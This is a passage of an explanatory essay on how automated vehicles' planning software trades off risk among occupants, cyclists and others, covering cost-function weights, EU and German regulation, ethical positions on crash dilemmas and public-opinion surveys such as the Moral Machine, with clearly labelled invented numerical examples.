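# Regulating what automated vehicles optimise in crash avoidance

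## What does a driving controller optimise, and where can a rule take hold?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Waymo opened a commercial robotaxi service using such a system in Austin, Texas, in March 2025 (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). These vehicles could hurt their own occupants, people in other vehicles, and vulnerable road users (pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), who have no vehicle body around them. Every choice of speed, gap or lane position changes how much danger each of these people faces. A human driver makes those choices by habit, moment by moment, whereas engineers make many of them in advance for an ADS, in software that runs in every vehicle of the type.

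*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) treats the general question as who bears how much risk in traffic, a view shared by an expert group that advised the European Commission. Discussion has often centred on the dilemma, the rare crash in which someone must be hurt and the software decides who, but on this view the dilemma is a limit case of risk management. A fleet that passes cyclists a little closer than it needs to, thousands of times a day, raises the general question without any dilemma.

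A law could set a mandated objective, meaning a requirement on what the controller may pursue or how it must weigh people's safety. The controller's computations determine what such a requirement would apply to.

### From sensor data to steering

For about two decades, engineers built automated vehicles as a chain of separate modules, and the chain is still the easiest way to explain the task. In Nebot and Berrio Perez's account, the first module is perception, which detects and classifies objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging), finds the drivable surface, and estimates where road users are and how fast they are moving. Prediction then forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning generates the vehicle's own path and speed, and control turns that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

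The planner is the part of the ADS that chooses where the vehicle will go in the next few seconds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, distinguishes operational functions, which work over milliseconds, from tactical functions, which work over seconds. Braking for an emerging hazard is operational, while the regulation's examples of tactical functions are lane choice, gap acceptance and overtaking. Most trade-offs between one person's safety and another's arise in the tactical functions.

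The planner inherits the errors of the modules before it. If perception places a cyclist half a metre too far to the right, the planner will calculate a comfortable gap that does not exist. Prediction is difficult for a different reason, which is that other people's intentions are unknown. *RACP* (Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver at a junction without signals who may go straight on or turn. Its planner uses a probability for each intention and a spread of positions around each predicted path.

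### How the planner picks a trajectory

A trajectory is a candidate path together with the speed along it. Many planners generate a large number of trajectories, throw out the unusable ones and keep the best of the rest. Mustafa and colleagues write the task in a general form:

choose the trajectory τ that minimises J(τ), subject to gⱼ(τ) ≤ bⱼ for every j

J is an objective function, the quantity that designers build or train a controller to maximise or minimise. Because the planner minimises it, J is also a cost function. Each gⱼ(τ) ≤ bⱼ is a constraint, a limit the chosen trajectory must stay within whatever its cost.

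To generate candidate trajectories, the planner takes a set of positions and speeds that the vehicle might reach in a few seconds (same speed, faster, slower; same lane, next lane, a slight shift within the lane) and joins the present state to each with a smooth curve. In *Waypoints Matter*, Barbera, Artuñedo and Villagra (2026) gave their generator a budget of 4,000 candidates per planning request over 60 metres of road. With evenly spaced target points, between 400 and 711 of the 4,000 were valid on average, depending on the spacing, and from some starting positions none were. Spacing affected reliability more than anything else they varied. This matters for regulation because a cost function ranks only the trajectories that the generator has produced, so the planner cannot choose a gentle manoeuvre that is missing from the sample, however well it would have scored.

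The controller must also satisfy constraints. Some are physical, such as how tightly a car can turn at a given speed. Others concern collisions, and these already allow some risk. Because the future positions of other people are uncertain, Mustafa and colleagues require only that the probability of coming within a safety distance stay below a chosen limit at each time step. A planner that guarded against every conceivable movement might find no way forward in a crowded street, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem.

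The planner computes the cost J of each surviving trajectory and selects the one with the lowest cost. *SGTP* (2026), a planner for automated racing, instead ranks the candidates by cost first, then selects the lowest-cost one that passes the checks for track boundaries and collisions. In Mustafa and colleagues' design, the vehicle carries out only the first step of the selected trajectory, then repeats the whole process with fresh observations.

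Sometimes no candidate trajectory satisfies every constraint. Geisslinger and colleagues sort trajectories into four levels of validity and choose from the highest level available. When no fully valid trajectory remains, their planner drops comfort and travel time from the cost function and minimises risk alone. A planner's constraints may therefore not be absolute, and someone has to decide what the planner does when it can't meet them all.

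### What λ means

Cost functions for driving usually combine safety, travel time and comfort, and often more besides. The one in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) includes the squared difference between the vehicle's speed and a target speed, along with a term for the distance covered, all in a weighted sum. Two terms are enough to show the principle:

J = risk + λ × delay

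A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm to that person, and here the risks are added up over everyone involved. If some people's risk is given more weight than others', the sum becomes what engineers call an ethical cost function. Geisslinger and colleagues measure harm on a scale from 0 to 1, which they fitted to US crash records so that it follows the probability of serious injury. The main input is the sudden change in each party's speed, which depends on mass. If an 1,800 kg car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and rides at 20 km/h, their formula gives a speed change of about 29 km/h for the cyclist and little more than 1 km/h for the car. The same collision probability therefore means a much higher risk for the cyclist than for the person in the car.

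λ (lambda) is the most extra risk the controller will accept to save one second. If risk is measured in millionths of a unit of harm, λ = 0.75 means that the controller will accept up to 0.75 millionths more to arrive a second earlier. Only the ratio between the weights affects which plan the controller chooses. If an engineer doubles the weights on both risk and delay, every plan's score changes but the ranking stays the same. An assurance that safety has "a weight of 1,000" is therefore meaningless without the other weights and their units.

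### A cyclist and an oncoming car

Overtaking shows the trade-off clearly, because giving a cyclist more room means moving further into the oncoming lane. *Planning for Safe Abortable Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Driving* (2021) presents a method that keeps intrusion into that lane small, maintains sufficient clearance, and can abort the manoeuvre if oncoming traffic makes it unsafe.

The example below and its numbers are invented. An automated vehicle with one occupant comes up behind a cyclist while a car approaches in the other lane. The planner has three valid trajectories. It can pass at once with 1.0 m of clearance, pass at once with 1.8 m by crossing the centre line into a short gap in oncoming traffic, or wait. Risks are in millionths of a unit of harm.

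| Invented option | Cyclist | Occupant | Oncoming driver | Total risk | Delay | J at λ = 0.5 | J at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close pass, 1.0 m | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 s | 10 | 10 |
| B: wide pass, 1.8 m | 3 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 0 s | 11 | 11 |
| C: wait | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 s | 8 | 12 |

The total to be minimised is 10 for A and 4 + 8λ for C, so the two tie at λ = 0.75 per second. Below that value the vehicle waits (C), and above it the vehicle passes the cyclist with a metre to spare (A). B ranks below A at every λ because it saves no more time and carries slightly more total risk. This ranking assumes that everyone's risk counts equally, and B ranks above A once the cyclist's risk counts for more than 1.2 times anyone else's.

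At the tipping point, a fleet that made the close pass a million times instead of waiting would save 8 million seconds (about 2,200 hours) and cause an expected six additional units of harm. Whoever sets λ at 0.8 has accepted that trade, perhaps without ever seeing it in those terms. A development team might see the same setting as a fix for a car that is too slow behind bicycles.

Giving weight to comfort also favours the close pass. Suppose that braking and accelerating again gives C four units of discomfort, each with weight κ. A now beats C when 8λ + 4κ exceeds 6, so with κ = 1 the threshold for λ drops from 0.75 to 0.25. An engineer who raises κ to give passengers a smoother ride also makes the close pass more likely, so comfort settings, like speed settings, affect safety.

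Customers can already adjust something similar in driver assistance, where a human remains responsible, rather than in an ADS. The manual for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles. They run from Sloth, which keeps the car under the speed limit, through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max, which is faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the US road safety regulator sought information from Tesla about Mad Max in October 2025, and that some drivers said on social media that cars in this mode could exceed posted limits. Another edition of the Tesla manual offers a fixed percentage above the detected limit and a "contextual" maximum speed that adapts to the driving scene. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, regards contextual speed control as a deviation from current legislation. None of these sources quantifies how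 much anyone's risk changes between settings, and Tesla's manuals describe how the car behaves without identifying the quantity in the software that the setting alters. Still, a driver who moves from Chill to Hurry makes the same kind of trade-off that λ represents, because higher speed saves time but makes any collision more harmful.

Some vehicles have no explicit λ. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe how developers of end-to-end systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data into driving, first train the network to imitate human drivers and then refine it with rewards for qualities such as safety margins and smoothness. The network still either passes the cyclist or waits, so its behaviour implies an exchange rate, but the code may contain no line where a regulator could read it.

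### Four places for a rule

A legislator who objects to the close pass can regulate the controller's objective, its constraints, the vehicle's observed behaviour, or outcomes on the road. The European Commission used all four in its 2022 regulation. The current consolidated version, which includes later changes, dates from 24 March 2026.

The 2022 text includes rules on the objective. It requires an ADS to "give the highest priority to the protection of human life", and it forbids ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside. In the cyclist example, a cap of 0.5 on λ would be a rule of this type, and the controller would choose C. A rule on the objective covers situations that no one thought to list, but it acts on a quantity inside the software that depends on the developer's own estimates. Suppose a developer's risk model gave the cyclist 3 millionths under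 A, where the true figure was 8. The vehicle could respect the cap and still pass close, because the computed objective would be lower for A (5) than for waiting (8). A regulator that caps the exchange rate therefore also has to check the risk model.

A constraint rules out some of the controller's options. The Commission limits the combined horizontal acceleration of vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers to 2.4 m/s², but allows them to exceed the limit in an emergency. Geisslinger and colleagues propose a maximum acceptable risk. In their example, which also involves a cyclist, the planner rejects an overtaking trajectory that is too risky because staying behind is a valid alternative. They add that speed limits already reflect an implicit trade-off between risk and traffic flow.

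A constraint is easier to state than a weight, but its effect depends on the controller's objective. Suppose a law required 1.5 m of clearance when passing a cyclist, which rules out A. A controller with λ = 0.8 would wait (C), because its objective is lower for C (10.4) than for B (11). A controller with λ = 1 would cross the centre line (B), because its objective is 12 for C and still 11 for B. The cyclist is safer in both cases, but in the second, total risk rises from 10 to 11, and the occupant and the oncoming driver bear the increase.

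Rules on observed behaviour need no access to the software. Under the 2022 regulation an ADS travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h, or a cyclist who does so at no more than 15 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in, the duty to avoid a collision applies only if the time left before impact exceeds a threshold. The values the Commission tabulates fit a short formula:

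threshold = closing speed ÷ (2 × braking) + 0.1 s + half the time the brakes need to reach full force

At a closing speed of 60 km/h this gives 1.64 seconds for an ordinary vehicle, which the Commission assumes can brake at 6 m/s². For a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers it gives 3.63 seconds, assuming braking at 2.4 m/s². But when a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, the Commission assumes 6 m/s² even with passengers standing. These figures amount to a judgement about how much hard braking a shuttle's passengers may be put through, and to protect whom, though the Commission does not express it in terms of weights.

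A behavioural test is limited because it shows only how a vehicle acts in the situations the tester has staged. If the invented risks were correct, a vehicle that made the close pass would have a λ above 0.75, but the tester could not tell whether it was 0.8 or 8.

Outcome rules apply to harm itself. The Commission requires manufacturers to report on safety in service. A footnote suggests an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours, but manufacturers may justify another measure. They must also take into account, where available, data from "competently and carefully driven" manual vehicles. Several laws use the competent and careful driver as the human standard for an ADS. If a unit of harm in the cyclist example is a death, a single close pass carries as much risk as 100 hours of driving at the suggested rate. Outcome rules catch faults from any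 source, including a bad sensor or a poor prediction, but only after people have been hurt. A total can also hide who was hurt. For example, A and B differ by one millionth overall but by five millionths for the cyclist.

### Type approval and the safety case

European authorities apply such rules mainly through type approval, deciding before sale whether a vehicle type meets the technical requirements. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, contrasts this with the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are in use. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year for vehicles and components. It examined Tesla's supervised system for more than eighteen months, on a test track and public roads, before approving it. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW also evaluated data from vehicles driven in Europe,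 gathered its own data, and continues to monitor the system.

No test programme can stage every encounter with a cyclist, so authorities also rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the 2022 regulation, the manufacturer supplies the argument and remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime. The authority verifies the argument through targeted spot checks and tests. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted its first global rules for automated driving. These rules go further in the same direction, and a session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

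Much then depends on what the manufacturer chooses to put in the file. The Commission's 2022 application template has entries for planning performance, an outline of the software architecture and acceptance criteria, but none for the weights in a cost function.

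## Whose safety should the controller weigh, and how heavily?

An authority that asked manufacturers for the weights in their cost functions would need some idea of what those weights ought to be. Philosophers have mostly approached this question through the trolley problem, though several philosophers and engineers think it is the wrong place to start. In Philippa Foot's original 1967 case, the driver of a runaway trolley can let it kill five workmen on one track or steer it towards a single workman on another. Newspapers often print a version with a car in place of the trolley and software in place of the driver.

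### Is the forced choice a distraction?

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, gives trolley cases four features. The vehicle must take one of two actions, it knows the outcome of each, each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and neither action can satisfy every party. Real emergencies rarely have the first two features. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes an oncoming bus that veers into an automated vehicle's lane on a two-lane bridge. The vehicle can leave the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past, which works only if the bus driver corrects in time. Goodall's primitive objective function multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, much like the risk term in the previous section. He considers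 determining the outcomes and their probabilities the hardest part technically, and determining their severity the hardest part morally.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argued that reasoning about risk differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes, and that trolley cases set aside legal and moral responsibility, which nobody can do after a real crash. De Freitas and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, went further and called the dilemmas too contrived to be of practical use. Keeling reports a version of this objection from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, that a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to be in a dilemma, and that a car fast enough to be in one probably lacks the control to choose. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2015) asked how a vehicle could know the number or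 condition of passengers in the next car, and warned that this uncertainty could frustrate even a deliberate ethical choice.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from physics that the dilemma mostly disappears. Braking and turning share the tyres' limited grip, so a car that swerves can't brake as hard. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² in total. A swerve that takes 4.8 m/s² sideways leaves 6.4 m/s² for braking, because the two combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle. A car doing 60 km/h, 15 metres from an obstacle, will hit it at about 22 km/h if it brakes in a straight line. If it swerves that hard and hits something else after the same distance, it will still be doing about 33 km/h. It may also skid and strike side-on, and Davnall cites figures for drivers that put the risk of death in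 a 30 mph impact at 3% from the front and 25% from the side. Davnall concludes that the car should make its best emergency stop, whoever is in front of it.

This applies to crashes in which the car's own motion is the main danger. Davnall concedes that braking does little against an oncoming truck, and Goodall thought that at highway speeds braking and swerving together would often work better than braking alone. Even so, Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also wants vehicles to brake by default until they can reliably estimate the extra risk of leaving their lane. Hölzer works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate.

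Even if braking resolves nearly every emergency, the vehicle has chosen long before then how fast to approach the crossing, how closely to follow the motorcycle ahead and where to position itself in its lane. A patent issued in 2014 to engineers on Google's driverless car project describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The car moves away from the truck and so towards the small car. No crash is imminent, and the move may well lower the total risk, but it shifts some of the risk from one driver to another who has no say in it.

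Over a fleet, such shares add up to injuries. If driving slightly nearer to the cycle lane adds one chance in ten million of seriously injuring a cyclist at each pass, 100,000 vehicles that each pass ten cyclists a day would seriously injure about 36 more people a year, over 365 million passes. No investigator could identify a crash in which the software "chose" a victim. On safety statistics, Hölzer similarly argues that a system could minimise the number of crashes partly by moving exposure from occupants to vulnerable road users.

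So the critics are right about emergencies, but the question of whose safety counts remains. Keeling also defends a modest use for the trolley cases themselves. The ideal gas law describes real gases well enough to be useful, even though no gas is ideal, and a simplified case can likewise isolate one morally relevant property at a time. In his account, a vehicle can use probabilities to represent how likely each outcome is, but someone must first decide what makes an outcome bad. Trolley cases can help test a proposed answer, even if they make poor specifications for software.

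### Six answers to one overtaking problem

The previous section's invented example of the cyclist can show where the positions differ. Suppose a lorry is following too closely for the vehicle to brake safely, so waiting is no longer an option. In a close pass, the cyclist bears 8 millionths of a unit of harm, and the occupant and the oncoming driver bear 1 millionth each. In a wide pass, the cyclist bears 3 millionths, the occupant 5 and the oncoming driver 3.

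| Position | Close pass | Wide pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants first | Occupant bears 1 | Occupant bears 5 | Close |
| Least total harm | Total 10 | Total 11 | Close |
| Protect the worst-off person | Highest individual risk 8 | Highest individual risk 5 | Wide |
| Spare people who did not create the risk | Cyclist and oncoming driver bear 9 | They bear 6 | Wide |
| Less weight for rule-breakers (oncoming driver is speeding and counts for 0.4) | Weighted total 9.4 | Weighted total 9.2 | Wide |
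| Equal treatment without counting numbers | No verdict yet | No verdict yet | Needs a further rule |

In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, told an interviewer that the company's cars would always prioritise their owners (Nyholm, 2023, *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*). A decent argument for putting occupants first is that they give up all control when they get into an automated vehicle, so its maker may owe them a special duty of care, much as a ferry company owes its passengers. There can also be less uncertainty about the vehicle's own occupants than about anyone its sensors detect outside.

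A rule that always puts occupants first would have the planner add any amount to a pedestrian's risk to slightly reduce the risk to a belted passenger protected by airbags. A milder rule might count occupants' risk 1.5 times as heavily as other people's, but that figure also needs a defence. A maker's duty of care means it must not neglect its passengers, but that doesn't explain why a stranger on the pavement, who gains nothing from the trip, should bear more risk to give them extra protection.

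**Least total harm.** Someone with an equal chance of being the occupant, the cyclist or the oncoming driver would expect less harm from the close pass (10 ÷ 3) than from the wide one (11 ÷ 3). The same reasoning favours the smallest total in every situation. This position gives no one's safety extra weight, but it still gives fragile people considerable protection, because the same collision harms a cyclist far more than a driver.

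Minimising total harm goes wrong when the vehicle can lower the total by hitting someone who took precautions or was already in danger. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, because he is more likely to live. In a harder case from Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement, and an automated car could accelerate into him, killing him and deflecting the skid. If harm is all that matters, the car must do it. Most people would let it brake, which suggests that doing harm counts for more than allowing it. A defender could build that distinction into the severity score, or forbid the software to use information about helmets, but either change concedes that the original total left something out.

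**The worst-off person.** The philosopher Derek Leben proposed an algorithm that estimates each person's chance of survival under each action and chooses the action that makes the lowest of those chances as high as possible. Keeling describes this rule and doubts that a car could have enough information to apply it. The rule is attractive because its choice can be justified to the person who comes off worst, since any alternative would have left somebody even worse off. The wide pass can be justified in this way.

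Leben's rule fails in other cases because it cannot weigh a small loss for one person against large gains for many. Suppose one action leaves a single person with a 50% chance of survival and everyone else safe, while another leaves ten people with a 51% chance each. The rule selects the second because 51% is higher than 50%, even though expected deaths rise from 0.5 to 4.9.

Nyholm reports that the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both criticise the trolley comparison for treating everyone in danger as equally innocent. On a real road, one party's recklessness often causes the emergency, and it seems fitting for that party to carry more of the danger than people who did not create it. In routine driving, this idea tends to favour people outside the vehicle, because a heavy vehicle that moves out to overtake creates the danger and its occupant benefits by arriving sooner.

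Nyholm and Smids describe a case that is difficult for this principle. A truck leaves its lane and heads for an automated car with five passengers, and the car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where an elderly pedestrian is walking. The truck driver created the risk, but the car cannot shift it back to the driver, so someone innocent must bear it. If the pedestrian's claim as a bystander is absolute, the five passengers die; otherwise, someone must decide how much weight the claim carries. Children raise another problem, because a six-year-old who runs into the road after a ball has caused the danger without being to blame for it.

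**Rule-breakers.** Giving less weight to people who break traffic rules seems closely related to the previous position and appeals to a similar sense of fairness: those who keep to the rules shouldn't bear the risks created by those who don't. Hölzer finds it ethically questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against those of people whose unlawful conduct caused the danger. In the table, the close pass wins by 10 to 11 when the speeding driver has full weight, but once he counts for less than half, the wide pass wins and he is put in more danger.

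But giving less weight to someone's life because they were at fault is a penalty that no court has imposed. Nyholm reports that the bioethicist John Harris does not want machines to "punish" people and condemn them to death. The evidence of fault would also be poor. Davnall considers drunken pedestrians who stumble into the road, and points out that illness or disability can also cause staggering and slurred speech. Much of the fairness argument still holds without any discount. A rule against endangering a bystander to save a jaywalker protects the bystander, and the car still brakes as hard for the jaywalker as for anyone else.

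Some people hold that the controller should treat everyone equally, without counting them, because each person's claim to life is complete in itself and five claims do not add up to something bigger than one. Ignoring both numbers and personal characteristics would also make sensing easier. Davnall notes that sensors at road level struggle to count people standing behind one another, and Hölzer says that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or status.

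Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, separate impartiality, which only excludes certain reasons, from the decision rule the planner still needs to choose a trajectory. That rule could be a random draw, alternation, or staying on course. They test these on a case in which a car is about to hit a mother and her child and could save either one by swerving one way or the other. Staying on course kills both. A draw among all three options has a one in three chance of killing both, although nobody gains from that outcome. Only a rule that gives some weight to the number of deaths excludes it. Ignoring numbers is even harder to accept when the choice is between one cyclist and a full bus.

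Every position fails in at least one of these cases when applied alone. A regulator can still sensibly start by weighting everyone's safety equally and keeping total harm low, since each of the other positions produces needless harm somewhere. The regulator then has to decide how much extra total harm to accept for a fairer spread. In the overtaking example, the fairer option raises the total from 10 millionths to 11, and no real risk model is accurate enough to distinguish the two. When totals are that close, protecting the most exposed person adds almost no measurable harm.

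### Should the user choose?

Reasonable people will still disagree about the weights, and one response is to let each user set them. The philosopher Jason Millar imagined a car on a mountain road that must either hit a child blocking the tunnel ahead or swerve into the wall and kill the person inside. He drew on medical ethics to propose that buyers should choose their own ethics settings, according to Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor turned this into an "ethical knob" in 2017. A passenger could turn it from altruistic, through impartial, to egoistic, and the manufacturer would have to make the vehicle carry out the choice. The knob allows for moral disagreement and gives the decision to someone who has a stake in the outcome and can answer for it.

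Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in the same year that the setting should be mandatory, because individual choice would leave everybody worse off. Suppose two cars share a road and each bears 5 units of harm when both use an impartial setting. A selfish setting cuts a car's own harm by 2 and adds 3 to the other car's, so if both cars use it, each bears 6.

| | Other car impartial | Other car selfish |
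|---|---|---|
| **Own car impartial** | Own 5, other 5 | Own 8, other 3 |
| **Own car selfish** | Own 3, other 8 | Own 6, other 6 |

The selfish setting leaves an owner 2 units better off whatever the other owner does, bearing 3 instead of 5 if the other car is impartial and 6 instead of 8 if it is selfish. Both owners therefore choose it, and each bears 6 when they could have borne 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions don't easily fix it, because an owner who stays impartial among selfish cars bears 8. A mandatory impartial setting gives both owners an outcome they prefer. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys that suggest the same temptation, in which people wanted other people's cars to minimise harm and their own to protect them.

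The argument for a mandate works only if self-protection harms other people more than it protects the occupants. If the selfish setting added only 1 unit to the other car, two selfish owners would bear 4 each and have no reason to want a mandate. Somebody has to measure whether the condition holds for actual vehicles and roads. It is plausible for a car that protects its occupants by swerving into the next lane, but false for one that does so by slowing down.

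A more basic objection is that pedestrians have no setting to bargain with. Suppose a new setting cuts the harm to each of two car owners from 5 units to 4, but adds 3 units to the harm of someone walking beside the road. Both owners gain, so there is no dilemma between them and they would happily agree to make the setting compulsory, even though total harm rises by 1. Car owners walk too, which softens the conflict, but children and people who can't afford such a car would lose from the setting far more often than they gained. A mandate based on mutual advantage among owners therefore gives pedestrians no protection. The law has to count harm to pedestrians because that harm matters, whether or not they have anything to trade.

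In *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, Nyholm (2018) treats the question as whether everyone should have the same ethics settings, but a law could also limit the settings in only one direction. It could let an adult travelling alone accept more risk to spare others, and forbid any setting that favours the occupant beyond the impartial point. People could then still choose the settings that impose nothing on strangers. A parent travelling with children would need a different rule, since the children haven't agreed to accept more risk.

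### What people say they want

The best-known attempt to measure public preferences on this question is the Moral Machine, an online game launched in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session showed the visitor 13 unavoidable accidents involving an automated car, and for each one the visitor clicked on the preferable of two outcomes. The scenarios varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, lawful crossing or jaywalking, fit or less fit, and higher or lower social status.

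Because several factors changed at once, the team used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each factor shifts the choice when the others vary. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, so when young faced old, visitors spared the young about three times in four. Preferences for sparing women and pedestrians were weak. Among the 492,921 people who answered a demographic survey, no subgroup reversed any preference. However, the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters that differed in the strength of their preferences.

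A sample this large makes the random error tiny, but it does not correct for bias in who took part. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, males outnumbered females three to one among the people who gave their details, and the most common age was 18. The game also specified every character and every death with certainty, and *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that the team acknowledged this limitation.

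Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, identified a different problem, which was that visitors could not ask for equal treatment. They put the same kinds of question to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and gave a random half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. Of those given the third option, 97.9% chose it. In a second study, they reworded that option so that the car still decided whom to kill but ignored personal features. Most people still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

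Awad and colleagues replied the same year, objecting that the first two options of the original question used the word "kill" and the third did not. The rewording had already reduced support for the equality answer by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also released unpublished data from 585,531 players who had set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Most still favoured the young, the lawful and the larger group, but on social status they now chose equality. Each slider started at an estimate based on the player's earlier choices, which could have anchored the answers, but the pattern also held among players who had moved the relevant slider.

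Both teams' data show that few people, asked directly, want cars to sort victims by status or gender. Views on age depend heavily on how the question is worded. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, in a 2025 book that Hölzer reviews, cite Bigman and Gray for the finding that 81.6% would still save the larger group when they could choose equality. Hölzer thinks the supplementary data for Bigman and Gray's second study show the reverse. Paulo and Kirchmair's reading seems likelier, because Bigman and Gray write that the second study differed substantially from the first only on lawfulness. In the first study, according to Awad and colleagues, saving more lives was the one exception to the preference for equality.

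Paulo and colleagues then asked what people mean by equality. Their participants rated dilemmas about age, status and gender in which the third option was a random choice, alternation or inaction. Participants mainly preferred impartiality, and found inaction the most attractive way to carry it out. This fits the case for braking in a straight line. It helps less with ordinary driving, where inaction has no clear meaning because following a motorcycle, for example, always requires choosing how large a gap to leave.

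### What opinion data can justify in law

Awad and colleagues argue that the data are worth collecting because the public won't use automated vehicles if it rejects how they behave, and any safety benefit is then lost. They never claimed that lawmakers should copy the results. The preference for sparing children conflicts with the German Ethics Commission's rule against distinctions by personal features, and Awad and colleagues say only that a government which follows the commission should expect to explain itself after a child dies.

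According to Nyholm, Harris rejects basing life-and-death decisions on gut reactions to cartoon-like scenes, because such decisions call for slow legal and moral deliberation. Himmelreich regards the problem as a social choice that needs a compromise between people with different values. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance to be workable, but argues that this isn't enough because a popular rule can still be wrong.

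Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice* that a policy gains support both from considered public preferences and from its fit with serious moral theories. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker. Hölzer reports that 61.1% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted people treated equally regardless of age, that Kantian and utilitarian theories disagree on the question, and that the right to non-discrimination then favours ignoring age. Hölzer objects that rights may exclude some options but still leave several to choose from.

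A legislature can legitimately use opinion surveys mainly to anticipate outrage at a rule and to choose between rules that are all defensible. Survey results can't make otherwise unlawful discrimination lawful, and a sample of volunteers does not have the standing of an elected parliament.

The dilemma surveys also don't contain the number a regulator needs, which is how much risk to an older person people would trade for a given cut in a child's risk. The 0.49 for age measures how often people spared the young. The Moral Machine included no trades like the one in the overtaking example, where the wide pass cuts the cyclist's risk by five millionths and raises the combined risk of two other people by six millionths.

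## Which laws already tell a vehicle how to weigh lives?

Germany and the European Union already limit how makers of driverless vehicles may weigh people's safety. Their laws prescribe no weights and mostly ban particular kinds of weighing. The bans go back to a German advisory body whose members disagreed about the most difficult one.

### From the Ethics Commission to the German Act

In 2016 the German transport ministry set up an Ethics Commission that included lawyers and philosophers. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and it reported in 2017. The federal government was to adopt its report, according to the World Economic Forum's *Germany has developed a set of ethical guidelines for self-driving cars* (2017). Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) traces the report's rules into legislation.

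Some of the Ethics Commission's rules are easy to accept, such as Rule 7, which puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 is more difficult. In it, the Commission banned any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution, in an unavoidable accident. It also banned offsetting victims against one another, but said that programming to reduce the number of injuries in general "may be justifiable". It added that people who help to create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

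It is hard to see how a programmer could reduce the number of injuries in general without ever preferring one victim to two, and the members of the Ethics Commission could not agree on an explanation. Part of their report follows the Constitutional Court, which held in a judgment on hijacked aircraft that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to mere instruments. Elsewhere the members point out that nobody knows who the victims will be when engineers write the software. If the programming lowers every road user's risk equally, it was in the interest even of the person it later harms. The Commission then declined to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, but in the next paragraph it suggested that minimising harm might be permissible where several people are already in imminent danger.

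German criminal lawyers had discussed a similar case for a century. In 1915 Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and can only choose whom to hit, and he thought a court should certainly not punish that driver. Kirchmair and the Ethics Commission both point out that excusing a driver after a crash doesn't establish how a programmer should instruct a vehicle in advance.

The German parliament passed its Act on Autonomous Driving in 2021. Under the new section 1e(2), no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act, a vehicle with an autonomous driving function needs an accident-avoidance system that

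- avoids and reduces harm;
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it must harm one or another, with human life at the top;
- gives no further weight to personal characteristics when every alternative endangers human life.

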